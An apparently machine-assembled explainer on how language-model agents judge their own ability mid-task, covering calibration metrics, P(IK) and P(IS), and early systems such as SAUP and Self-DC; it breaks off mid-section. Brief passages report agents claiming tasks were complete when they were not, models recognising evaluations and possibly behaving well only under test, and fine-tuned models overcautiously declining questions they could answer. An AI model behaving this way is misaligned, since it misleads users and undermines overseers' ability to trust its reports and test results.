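# Self-awareness in language-model agents: how an agent judges its own ability while it acts

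## What does self-awareness mean for an agent that acts in many steps?

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions in an environment and reading the results. A task such as buying a product on a website or moving objects around a simulated house usually takes many steps, any of which can go wrong. An agent that can tell when the next step is beyond it can think again, look something up, ask a person, or abandon the attempt before wasting more effort. Agentic self-awareness is an agent's ability to judge whether it can act correctly on its own in the current situation, and to act on that judgement. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced a slightly longer form of the term in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, using it for an ability that experimenters can train and measure.

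### A household task

Qiao and colleagues tested their agents in two environments, one of which is ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. The agent reads a short description of a room and replies with commands such as "go to fridge 1". *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes six types of task. One is to heat an object, such as a potato, and put it somewhere, such as the countertop. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) lists the steps: find the object, pick it up, go to a microwave, heat it, find the right place and put it down.

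This is harder than it sounds. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper on training agents through reward, reproduces the opening description of one kitchen, which lists 29 places, thirteen of them cabinets, but not their contents. So the agent has to start with a guess about where people keep potatoes, and judge whether the guess is good enough to act on or whether a hint would save it a long search.

Suppose an agent picks up a tomato instead of a potato, then sees the potato on the dining table and tries to take it. The simulator lets an agent hold only one object at a time, so it replies "Nothing happens". It gives the same reply to an ungrammatical command or a wrong object name, so the agent learns that it failed but not why. The agent can't tell from the reply whether it could find the mistake by thinking again or is missing a rule of the simulator. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent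 that always picks its top-ranked command tends to repeat a failing one indefinitely. They addressed this with a mechanical rule that made the agent generate alternative wordings after a failure.

Other judgements concern the attempt as a whole. After searching twenty empty cabinets and shelves, the agent should question whether it will find the potato at all. Once a potato is on the countertop, the agent needs to judge whether it has finished, because a cold potato in the right place meets only one of the three conditions that ALFWorld's partial scoring counts. Agents do get this wrong outside simulated kitchens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

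### The agent loop

Qiao and colleagues describe such a setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step without seeing everything. It starts from a task $u$ (the hot potato) and a state $s$, which includes everything about the kitchen, even what is behind closed doors. When the agent takes an action $a$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent receives only an observation $o$, such as the contents of the cabinet it has just opened, and never sees the full state $s$.

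What the agent has to go on is therefore its history up to step $t$:

$$h_t = (u, a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$$

A complete history, from the task to the end of the attempt, is a trajectory. The rule that turns a history into the next action is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters of the language model:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

In words: given everything so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the agent draws one.

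This formula does not represent doubt. The policy produces an action after every history, even when the model has no basis for choosing one. The action probabilities do not automatically represent doubt either. A model that has learned by imitating expert trajectories may put 95% on "take potato 1" because experts usually did that next, but the command will still fail if the agent is holding a tomato. Qiao and colleagues describe training that only fits this formula as similar to rote memorisation.

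### The definition

KnowSelf is a training method meant to teach an agent to judge "whether itself has the ability to provide the correct next action" in its present situation. It divides situations into three kinds by what the agent can do. In "fast thinking", the agent gives the correct action straight away. In "slow thinking", it finds the correct action after reflecting on a first attempt. In "knowledgeable thinking", it needs outside information to find the correct action. The method teaches the model to mark which kind of situation it is in.

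The same history can be classified differently for different agents, since a large model may easily complete a step for which a small one needs a manual. The classification also changes within a single attempt. This is why the paper separates its subject from older work on which facts a model knows. A model can correctly answer that microwaves heat potatoes and still get stuck three steps later, when its action returns "Nothing happens".

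The definition covers only the next action. Opening the next unopened cabinet can be the correct action twenty times in a row, and the agent can still fail because it runs out of steps before it reaches the potato. An agent that knows it can act correctly now still needs a separate estimate of whether it will succeed in the end.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have long studied two abilities together as metacognition: judging one's own processing and acting on that judgement. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split a thinking system into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a list, and the meta-level holds a model of how the work is going. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, which then exerts control over the object-level to start, continue or end an action. Control brings in no information from the object-level, so it needs a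 logically separate monitoring component.

Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens mention a mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. An agent would be in that position if its internal activations reliably signalled trouble and it still issued the failing command. The reverse is an agent that consults a manual before every command, whether or not it needs to. Qiao and colleagues criticize much earlier work for this kind of "flood irrigation", in which designers give the agent knowledge and feedback at every step. This costs money and, in their experiments with a small model, could even hurt performance.

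People are a poor standard for self-monitoring. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall everything on the coming test, but then recalled 49%. Their control worked, since they stopped studying when they judged that they had learned enough, but that judgement was wrong. But people do monitor themselves throughout a task. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, a paper on reasoning and problem solving, describes confidence judgements that arise before, during and after the work and can trigger a change of course. An agent also needs to judge itself at all these stages, from its first guess about the potato to its claim that the job is done.

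*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no consensus on what "metacognition" means for language models. Many papers use the word for a model rereading and revising its output, which need not involve assessing its own ability. One paper uses it to mean evaluating competence from internal representations, and another uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's belief that it knows a claim, true or false. The strictest definition in the survey requires observable signs that a model changed strategy when the task changed, in a case where keeping the old strategy would have hurt its performance. A good result under one definition is little evidence of a good result under the others. Van Duijn and colleagues handle this problem sensibly by asking, for each finding, what the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the model uses the result to steer what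 it does next. They find weaker evidence for steering than for monitoring.

### Consciousness and situational awareness

Agentic self-awareness does not imply an inner life, although the everyday word "self-awareness" suggests one. Philosophers call an inner life phenomenal consciousness, and Thomas Nagel's test for it is whether there is "something it is like" to be the creature. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that metacognition could in principle exist without consciousness, and that most animals do badly at metacognition though they plausibly feel pleasure and pain. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, treat awareness as a functional capacity that can be measured. They distinguish metacognition from self-awareness, by which they mean a system's recognition of its own identity, knowledge and limits. Agentic self-awareness draws on both. Qiao and colleagues blur the line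 between agentic self-awareness and consciousness in their closing remarks, where they speculate that a self-conscious AI might escape human control, but their experiments measure how well agents complete tasks and provide no evidence about that possibility.

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually refers to a model's knowledge of what it is. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) requires that the model know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, that it be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and that it apply this knowledge to itself. The paper illustrates the last requirement with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but does nothing until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. The worry is that a model could recognise a safety test and behave well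 only while the test lasts. Current models do often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), all twelve models studied could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use well above chance. But recognising tests doesn't help a household agent judge its own steps, and the agent could judge every step perfectly without knowing that ALFWorld is a benchmark.

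Researchers who study pilots, drivers and surgeons use a similar term, "situation awareness", which *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* traces to ergonomics research in aviation. The dominant account, by Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) counted 38 tools for measuring it but found no universally accepted operational definition. Situation awareness concerns the world outside the agent. An agent can perceive the microwave, understand that the potato is cold, and foresee that it will stay cold, without knowing the command that heats it.

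Researchers have begun to mix the two literatures. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) lists two tests under one heading: one with over 13,000 questions about models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and one built on perception, comprehension and projection. Qiao and colleagues define situational awareness as understanding an environment and how it changes, then cite Berglund and colleagues as an example of research on it in language models.

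### Calibration and discrimination

Experimenters usually test an agent's monitoring by getting its own estimate of the chance that it will succeed. These estimates can be good in two ways. Calibration is agreement between the estimates and actual success rates, so that an agent completes about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the tendency to give higher estimates for tasks the agent completes than for tasks it fails.

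An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it will complete and which it will fail, and vice versa. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and both complete the same six and fail the other four. Agent A estimates its chance of success at 0.6 before every task. Agent B estimates 1.0 before each task it will complete and 0.9 before each task it will fail.

| | Stated chance, six successes | Stated chance, four failures | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
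|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Agent B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.324 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into groups with similar stated chances, takes the gap in each group between the average stated chance and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

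Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of that group that succeeded, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average stated chance of success. Agent A has one group, with an average stated chance of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.6, so its error is zero. Agent B's group of six successes adds no error. Its other group contains four tenths of the cases and has an average stated chance of 0.9 but no successes, so Agent B's error is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

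AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Agent B orders all of them correctly and scores 1, while Agent A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the chance level. The measure works for any yes-or-no judgement. In the test-recognition study by Li and colleagues, the twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means an evaluation transcript received a higher number than a real one in about 89 of 100 random pairings.

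The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated chance $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a convenient summary but sometimes misleading. Here, Agent A gets the better score even though its estimates don't distinguish between tasks.

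Suppose both agents must ask a person whenever their stated chance of success falls below 0.8. Agent A asks ten times, six of them needlessly, while Agent B never asks and fails four tasks. If the threshold is raised to 0.95, Agent B asks about exactly the four tasks it would have failed, but Agent A still asks about all ten. A designer with past results can correct Agent B's numbers, provided the pattern holds on new tasks. No threshold or rescaling can make Agent A ask only about the tasks it would fail, because it gives every task the same number.

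## How does it differ from knowing which facts one knows?

Researchers asked whether a model can tell which questions it can answer before they asked whether an agent can judge its next step. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer from its trained parameters and those it can't. Qiao and colleagues contrast this "static factual knowledge" with the changing situations an agent has to judge. The contrast is mostly right, but it doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is factual.

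### Tests of factual self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer to a question. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target value of P(IK) was two thirds. They added a small output layer and trained it together with the model to predict this value from the question alone. On new trivia questions, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated.

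The skill carried over only partly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the same model scored 0.687 at predicting which Python functions it could write. It scored 0.606 on a test of completing passages, where it gave low estimates to nearly everything. Kadavath and colleagues worried that the model might just be learning which questions are hard for everyone. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. So the estimates reflect some self-knowledge, though perhaps not much.

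Some questions have no answer, and a model should recognise those too. Yin, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) with SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable questions, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 similar questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. A program counted a response as doubtful if it closely matched any of a set of uncertain-sounding sentences. Models were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that received doubtful responses with the share of doubtful responses that were to unanswerable questions. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

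This is weak evidence that a model knows its own limits, because the unanswerable questions are ones nobody can answer. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, yet its F1 score would have fallen if it had admitted ignorance on more of those it got wrong.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama-2-7b-chat and treated a question as known only if all ten were right. By that standard, the model knew 45.05% of the test questions. They measured truthfulness as the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly declined. Telling the model to reply "I don't know" where appropriate gave 66.93%. Fine-tuning it on its own known and unknown questions raised this to 74.75% but made it overcautious, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell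 from 37.36% to 28.57%. The best method, which used a trained reward model to choose among ten responses, reached 78.96% truthfulness and recovered the lost correct answers.

The labels have to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on questions labeled by whether another model, Baichuan2-7B, knew the answers, Llama declined to answer more than a third of all test questions despite knowing the answers.

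Current models are far ahead of all of these, but researchers still use the tests. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, includes SelfAware among its benchmarks but reports only how often a model declines the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. Researchers have meanwhile turned to agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 papers and found almost no agent-focused work from before 2024 and rapid growth since.

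### From P(IK) to P(IS)

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended P(IK) to agents. They call their version P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". With $u$ for the task and $M$ for the underlying model, it is

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) := P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } u \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available at the time of the estimate, which might be a bug report alone, the first half of an attempt, or a finished patch. The agent that makes the estimate can be different from the one that does the work, but both must run on the same model.

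P(IK) is the special case in which the task is a question, the attempt is a single answer, and the only information is the question. Kaddour and colleagues contrast recalling the capital of France with fixing a bug through a sequence of file edits, commands and test runs.

The two probabilities can differ widely for the same model and question. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. An agent with a search engine could reasonably give a high P(IS) before reading anything, because it only has to find the article. P(IS) therefore depends on the agent's tools and step budget as well as the model.

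An agent's judgment of its own ability is also much harder to check. Thirty short answers to a trivia question are quick to generate, but one coding attempt in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments could take about 15 minutes. A single success or failure doesn't show whether an estimate of 70% was right for that task, so researchers have to pool many tasks and compare the estimates with the overall success rate.

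### What changes when the model acts

An agent's actions change its environment, which answering a factual question does not do. Picking up a tomato, for example, changes which commands will work next. Each action also becomes part of the text from which the agent chooses the next one. Mistakes can therefore lead to more mistakes, a pattern that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on long tasks, calls self-conditioning. A manual review of failed attempts in that paper found something like it in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. These figures are rough because, as the paper notes, judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

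A trivia question has one answer, though its wording may vary, so Kadavath and colleagues could grade responses by comparing strings. An agent looking for a potato may face thirteen cabinets, several of them equally sensible places to start. Lin and colleagues give the example of two different database queries that return the same result. Methods that treat disagreement among a model's samples as a sign of ignorance can therefore mislead, since an agent may vary its actions because several would work. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) have another model judge whether two whole attempts reached the same outcome. Qiao and colleagues compare each action with a single expert action, which is simpler but counts a good alternative as an error.

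Lin and colleagues also point out that there may be no clear way to label a step as good or bad during an attempt, because its value depends on later choices. For example, putting the tomato down helps only if the agent then goes back for the potato. A trivia answer, by contrast, is right or wrong as soon as the model gives it.

A wrong trivia answer stays wrong but doesn't affect the next question, whereas an agent's error can ruin everything after it unless the agent undoes it. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. Two agents with the same chance of failure may need different responses if one can recover easily and the other is about to do something irreversible.

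An agent can also try to resolve its uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues had to supply the rodeo article to their model, whereas an agent can search for it. What the agent should do depends on why it is unsure. A search can fill a gap in knowledge, but only the user can clarify an ambiguous request, and if a tool is unreliable, querying it again may be enough. A stated confidence of 0.6 does not distinguish between these cases.

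### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If errors are independent and any error is fatal, its chance of success is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

An agent that can repair its errors is more likely to succeed. If it notices and undoes half of them without using extra steps, the rate of fatal errors drops from 5% to 2.5% per step, and its chance of success over 20 steps rises to $0.975^{20}$, about 60%. If instead each error only wastes a step and the agent has a budget of 22 steps, it succeeds when it makes no more than two errors, which happens 91% of the time.

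Correlation between errors can change the result just as much. Suppose the agent gets every step right in nine tasks out of ten, but in the tenth it is missing some rule and gets each step right only half the time. Its average is still 95% per step (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95), but it now completes 90% of its tasks even if every error is fatal. At the other extreme, if every attempt contains exactly one fatal error, equally likely to fall on any of the 20 steps, then every attempt fails even though each step is right in 95% of attempts.

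| Pattern of errors, with each step right 95% of the time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Independent, all fatal | 36% |
| Independent, half repaired at no cost | 60% |
| Independent, each wastes one step, two steps to spare | 91% |
| All fatal, concentrated in one task out of ten | 90% |
| Exactly one fatal error in every attempt | 0% |

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, argues that success depends more on noticing failures and recovering from them than on the quality of each step. Results from ALFWorld suggest that recovery is common but often comes too late. Lin and colleagues used the simulator's planner, which can compute the remaining steps to the goal, to follow two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, through attempts of up to 50 steps. After the first error, the agent got back to where it had been in about 60% of cases, but only 10% of Qwen's attempts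 and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Game difficulty probably contributes too, since hard games produce more errors and more failures.

### Step-level and trajectory-level calibration

Since the same step accuracy can go with such different results, an agent could be perfectly calibrated about its steps and badly wrong about its task. Lin and colleagues make this precise with two definitions. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ achieves its local goal and 0 if it fails, and let $c_t$ be the agent's confidence in that step. The agent has step-level calibration if, for every value $p$ that it gives,

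$$\Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p$$

Now let $Y$ be 1 if the whole attempt succeeds, and let $\hat{R}(h_t)$ be the agent's estimate, given the history $h_t$, that it will. This is an estimate of P(IS) made after step $t$. Trajectory-level calibration requires that

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r) = r$$

for every estimate $r$, and separately at every step $t$. Without the second condition, an agent that was too pessimistic early on and too optimistic later could pass as calibrated on average.

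Lin and colleagues' first proposition is that step-level calibration doesn't ensure that the product of the step confidences is a calibrated estimate for the trajectory. They prove it with a coin. An agent must get two steps right, and the same fair coin decides both. The agent gives each step a 50% chance, which is correct. If heads makes both steps succeed, the attempt succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, it never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases. In general, for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

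$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Here $\sigma_t$, the standard deviation of $Y_t$, equals $\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$. Calibrated confidences are enough to recover $p_1$ and $p_2$, but not $\rho$.

Multiplication does work with the right factors. The chance that every step succeeds is exactly the product of the terms $q_t$, where $q_t$ is the chance that step $t$ succeeds given that all earlier steps did. In the example with one hard task in ten, an agent that has taken five correct steps is almost certainly on an easy task, so its chance of getting the sixth right is 99.8%, well above the average of 95%. The second proposition relates the two numbers:

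$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k\,\sigma_k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the overall success rate at step $k$, $R_{k-1}$ is the chance that all earlier steps were right, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and success at all earlier steps. The last factor grows as $R_{k-1}$ falls, so even a weak correlation can have a large effect late in a long attempt.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, where they counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of attempts will have no errors in those steps, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. Errors were concentrated in some attempts, while others had none. Differences in difficulty between games explain some of this, but repeated attempts at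 the same game also showed a positive correlation. Depending on how a correct step was defined, the correlation ranged from 0.035 under the lenient rule to 0.395 when each step had to make progress.

When successes on different steps are positively correlated, multiplying the true success rates of the steps underestimates the chance of completing the whole task, but overconfidence at each step raises the agent's estimate. If an agent claims 97% confidence per step when its true success rate is 95%, it will estimate a 54% chance of completing 20 independent steps, when the true chance is 36%. In chains of four maths or trivia questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

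Redefining a correct step as one after which success is still possible gets around the first proposition, but judging steps by this standard still requires the same kind of estimate as P(IS). In the second coin example, a first step that succeeds on heads also guarantees that the next will fail, so it would no longer count as correct. The agent needs an estimate because it usually can't observe whether success is still possible.

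### How well does the contrast hold?

Gaps in factual knowledge are one cause of failed steps. An agent in ALFWorld can hold only one object at a time, and the agent with the tomato may fail because it doesn't know this. The rule is a static fact that an experimenter could test with a quiz question. What Qiao and colleagues call "knowledgeable thinking" will often be a response to an ordinary knowledge gap that appears during a task.

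The older work also sometimes went beyond factual recall and fixed judgements. Kadavath and colleagues tested arithmetic and programming, where knowing the answer means being able to work it out. Their P(IK) also changed with context, rising when the model was given the rodeo article or helpful hints for maths problems. It was lower when the hints were wrong, though wrong hints still partly misled the model.

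Some agent benchmarks are close to question answering with a tool attached. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, and it becomes an agent task once the model may search before it answers. In Lin and colleagues' run of 300 questions, the agent had two actions, search and finish, and 201 attempts took exactly three steps. Such an agent mostly has to judge whether it knows the answer yet, which is P(IK) with a growing context. Good self-assessment on a three-step search is therefore weak evidence of good self-assessment on a 50-step task. In Lin and colleagues' survey, the most common pairing of method and setting was measuring agreement among samples in retrieval tasks, with 18 papers. They suggest that methods for single questions transfer readily to retrieval because its tasks are often short and easy to grade.

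But agents can also fail even when they know the relevant facts. An agent may know that microwaves heat potatoes but lose track of whether it has already heated the potato. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* studies such failures with a simple task designed to separate them from gaps in planning and knowledge.

Confidence measures built for single answers also work for agents in some settings but not others. Bouchard and Chauhan tested them on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Among the methods that needed little computation, asking the model to assess its own transcript worked best in most settings, but no type of method was reliable everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the probability the model gave to its first action predicted success with an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than chance. Averaging this probability over all its actions gave 0.73. Many of their estimates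 have wide margins of error. Measuring an agent's confidence also requires choosing which steps to measure, a choice that doesn't arise with a single answer.

A more direct test would train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on factual questions and check whether it also detects wrong actions. Lin and colleagues found no study that had tried this on long tool-use tasks, so it is unclear how far the two abilities share a mechanism.

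The part of Qiao and colleagues' contrast that still holds is a difference in what the model has to judge. P(IK) concerns an answer the model could give now, whether it recalls a fact or works out a sum. An agent has to judge where it stands in a situation that its earlier actions helped create, and it can investigate further before it commits. Knowing which facts it lacks will help, but the agent also has to judge whether a mistake is reversible and whether enough steps remain to fix it.

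## What did the first self-aware agents do?

Qiao and colleagues list five earlier systems, dating from December 2023 to February 2025, as "initial attempts" at agents with situational awareness. The term can mean awareness of one's surroundings or of oneself. Two of the systems track only what is happening around the agent, while the other three use some estimate of what the model knows or how sure it is.

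### Watching the scene and the user

The oldest of the five, *LLM-SAP* (Wang and Zhong, 2023), makes plans for a household robot. It gives a model a written description of a hazard, such as a toddler reaching for a hot pot, and a list of 56 actions the robot could take. The prompt, which follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, tells the model to consider what the people, animals and objects in the scene need and how events might develop. The model writes its plan as a finite state machine, a program that sets out possible situations, what to do in each, and what leads from one to the next. For example, if the toddler ignores a distraction and gets burned, the robot switches to emergency measures. A second model can score the plan and comment on it, and the first model then revises the plan until it scores higher than a reference plan.

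Three people ranked the plans that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-2 wrote for 24 scenes, with and without the prompt. GPT-4's average rank out of six, where 1 is best, was 1.21 with the prompt and 2.04 without it, and the other two models also did better with it. Language models were only moderately good at judging the plans. GPT-4 and Claude-2 each agreed with the human ranking on 53 of 70 pairs, and GPT-4 put only 4 of 46 groups of four in the right order.

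No robot carried out any of these plans, so the rankings show only how sensible the plans looked. One plan did allow for a robot's limits. An office chair was blocking a person in a wheelchair, and GPT-4 with the prompt chose to drag the office chair away because a typical robot would struggle to pick it up. But that choice drew on general knowledge about robots, and the agent never estimates whether it can carry out its own plan.

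The agent in *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) monitors events on a user's computer, such as typing, browsing and incoming email. After each event, it either proposes a task or stays silent. For example, if someone emails the user to suggest a meeting, the agent might offer to schedule it. The aim is to make proposals that the user accepts, and silence counts as a success when the user needs no help.

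Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 6,790 simulated events and tested them on 233 events from real computer use. A separate model, trained on human judgements, stood in for the user. The better fine-tuned model, based on Qwen2-7B, reached an F1 score of 66.47%, slightly above GPT-4o's 64.60%. It had perfect recall, but half of its proposals were unwanted. When GPT-4o could revise its proposals after feedback from the simulated user, the share of unwanted proposals fell from 52% to 45%, but recall fell from 98% to 57%.

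This agent bases its prediction on recent events, the user's activity and the state of the computer, not on its own abilities. It could correctly predict that the user wants a meeting, offer to schedule it, and then fail to operate the calendar.

### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, measured the uncertainty of the agent itself, in question answering with a search tool. They give the example of a woman who asks whether she can use security footage of a neighbour in her garage as evidence in court. The agent finds a definition of surveillance and concludes that she can, without checking privacy law or the rules on evidence. The final step may look confident although the reasoning went wrong earlier, so SAUP combines the uncertainty of all $N$ steps:

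$$U_{\text{agent}} = \sqrt{\frac{(W_1U_1)^2 + (W_2U_2)^2 + \cdots + (W_NU_N)^2}{N}}$$

Here $U_i$ is the uncertainty of step $i$, based on the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its own thought and action. $W_i$ is a "situational weight", which is larger when the attempt seems to be going off course. Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Using only the last step would give 0.2, while the formula gives 0.38 with all weights equal to 1. If the second step gets a weight of 2 because its search returned something irrelevant, the result rises to 0.71.

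The weights come from two distances that a small language model estimates. One is how far the attempt has drifted from the question, and the other is how badly the latest observation fits the action that produced it. In the simplest version, the weight is the sum of the two distances. The main version feeds them into a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen state from a series of measurements. Here that state is whether the attempt is on course, moderately off or badly off, and the model is trained on examples that people have labelled.

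The benefit varied a great deal. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning, SAUP distinguished Llama 3 8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.599 for the best existing measure. Combining the steps without weights gave only 0.584, so the gain came from the weights. The simple sum of distances, which needs no labelled examples, reached 0.755, and with the 70B model it beat the main version by 0.809 to 0.783. Most of the useful information on StrategyQA therefore seems to come from how well the search results fit the question and the agent's actions, and less from how sure the model was of its words. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, however, SAUP scored 0.778 against 0.772 for an existing measure, and an unweighted average of the steps did slightly better than both.

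SAUP monitors the agent's uncertainty but does not control what the agent does. It produces an uncertainty score after the agent has answered, and the agent never uses that score. A designer could withhold answers with high uncertainty or have the agent start again, but Zhao and colleagues did not test either option.

### Choosing between memory and search

*Self-DC* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used a model's confidence to decide what the model would do next. It was designed for questions that mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, such as whether the US president in 2024 is the same person as in 2018. A model whose training data end in 2023 can recall the earlier president but has to look up the later one. Searching for the whole question often returns irrelevant pages.

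Self-DC first obtains the model's confidence $c$ that it can answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then applies a rule:

$$\text{next step} = \begin{cases} \text{answer from memory} & \text{if } c \ge \alpha+\beta \\ \text{split the question} & \text{if } \alpha-\beta < c < \alpha+\beta \\ \text{search} & \text{if } c \le \alpha-\beta \end{cases}$$

After a split, the model applies the same procedure to each part and combines the answers. It searches if a question cannot be split further or has already gone through three rounds of splitting. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trying values on a small set of questions. For GPT-4o-mini on their own dataset, CuQA, they used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the model splits questions when its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.7.

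They measured confidence in two ways: by asking the model for a number, and by averaging the probabilities it gave to the words of a short answer. On the 500 test questions in CuQA, GPT-4o-mini got these results, with the same model grading the answers:

| Method | Searches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 46.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with worked examples | 0 | 50.8% |
| Self-DC, stated confidence | 78 | 53.8% |
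| Self-DC, word probabilities | 468 | 56.4% |
| One search per question | 500 | 55.4% |
| IRCoT, which searches between reasoning steps | about 1,500 | 64.6% |

Wang and colleagues prefer word probabilities because they give higher accuracy, but the word-probability version saved only 6% of the searches. About 90% of its confidence scores were below 0.5, so the rule sent most questions straight to search. The version with stated confidence seems to be the better compromise, because it made 84% fewer searches than one per question and lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Its confidence scores were crude, as the most common values were 0 and 0.9 and finer gradations were rare. IRCoT was much more accurate than either version, at three times the cost of searching once per question. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, the word-probability version beat it by 66.4% to 61.4%.

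Splitting questions into sub-questions was unreliable. Accuracy was 33.3% on CuQA's hard questions, which combine several easier ones, and 58.8% on the rest. Wang and colleagues traced 40% of the errors they examined to repetitive sub-questions. So a model can be right to doubt that it can answer a question and still split it badly.

### SMART: deciding at each step whether to use a tool

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, set out to reduce tool overuse, in which a model calls a tool for a task it could have done without one. Let $Q$ be all the questions in a test, $P$ those that the model answers correctly without tools, and $P_{\text{tool}}$ those in $P$ for which it calls a tool anyway when it has the option. The overuse rate is

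$$\mathcal{O} = \frac{|P|}{|Q|}\cdot\frac{|P_{\text{tool}}|}{|P|}$$

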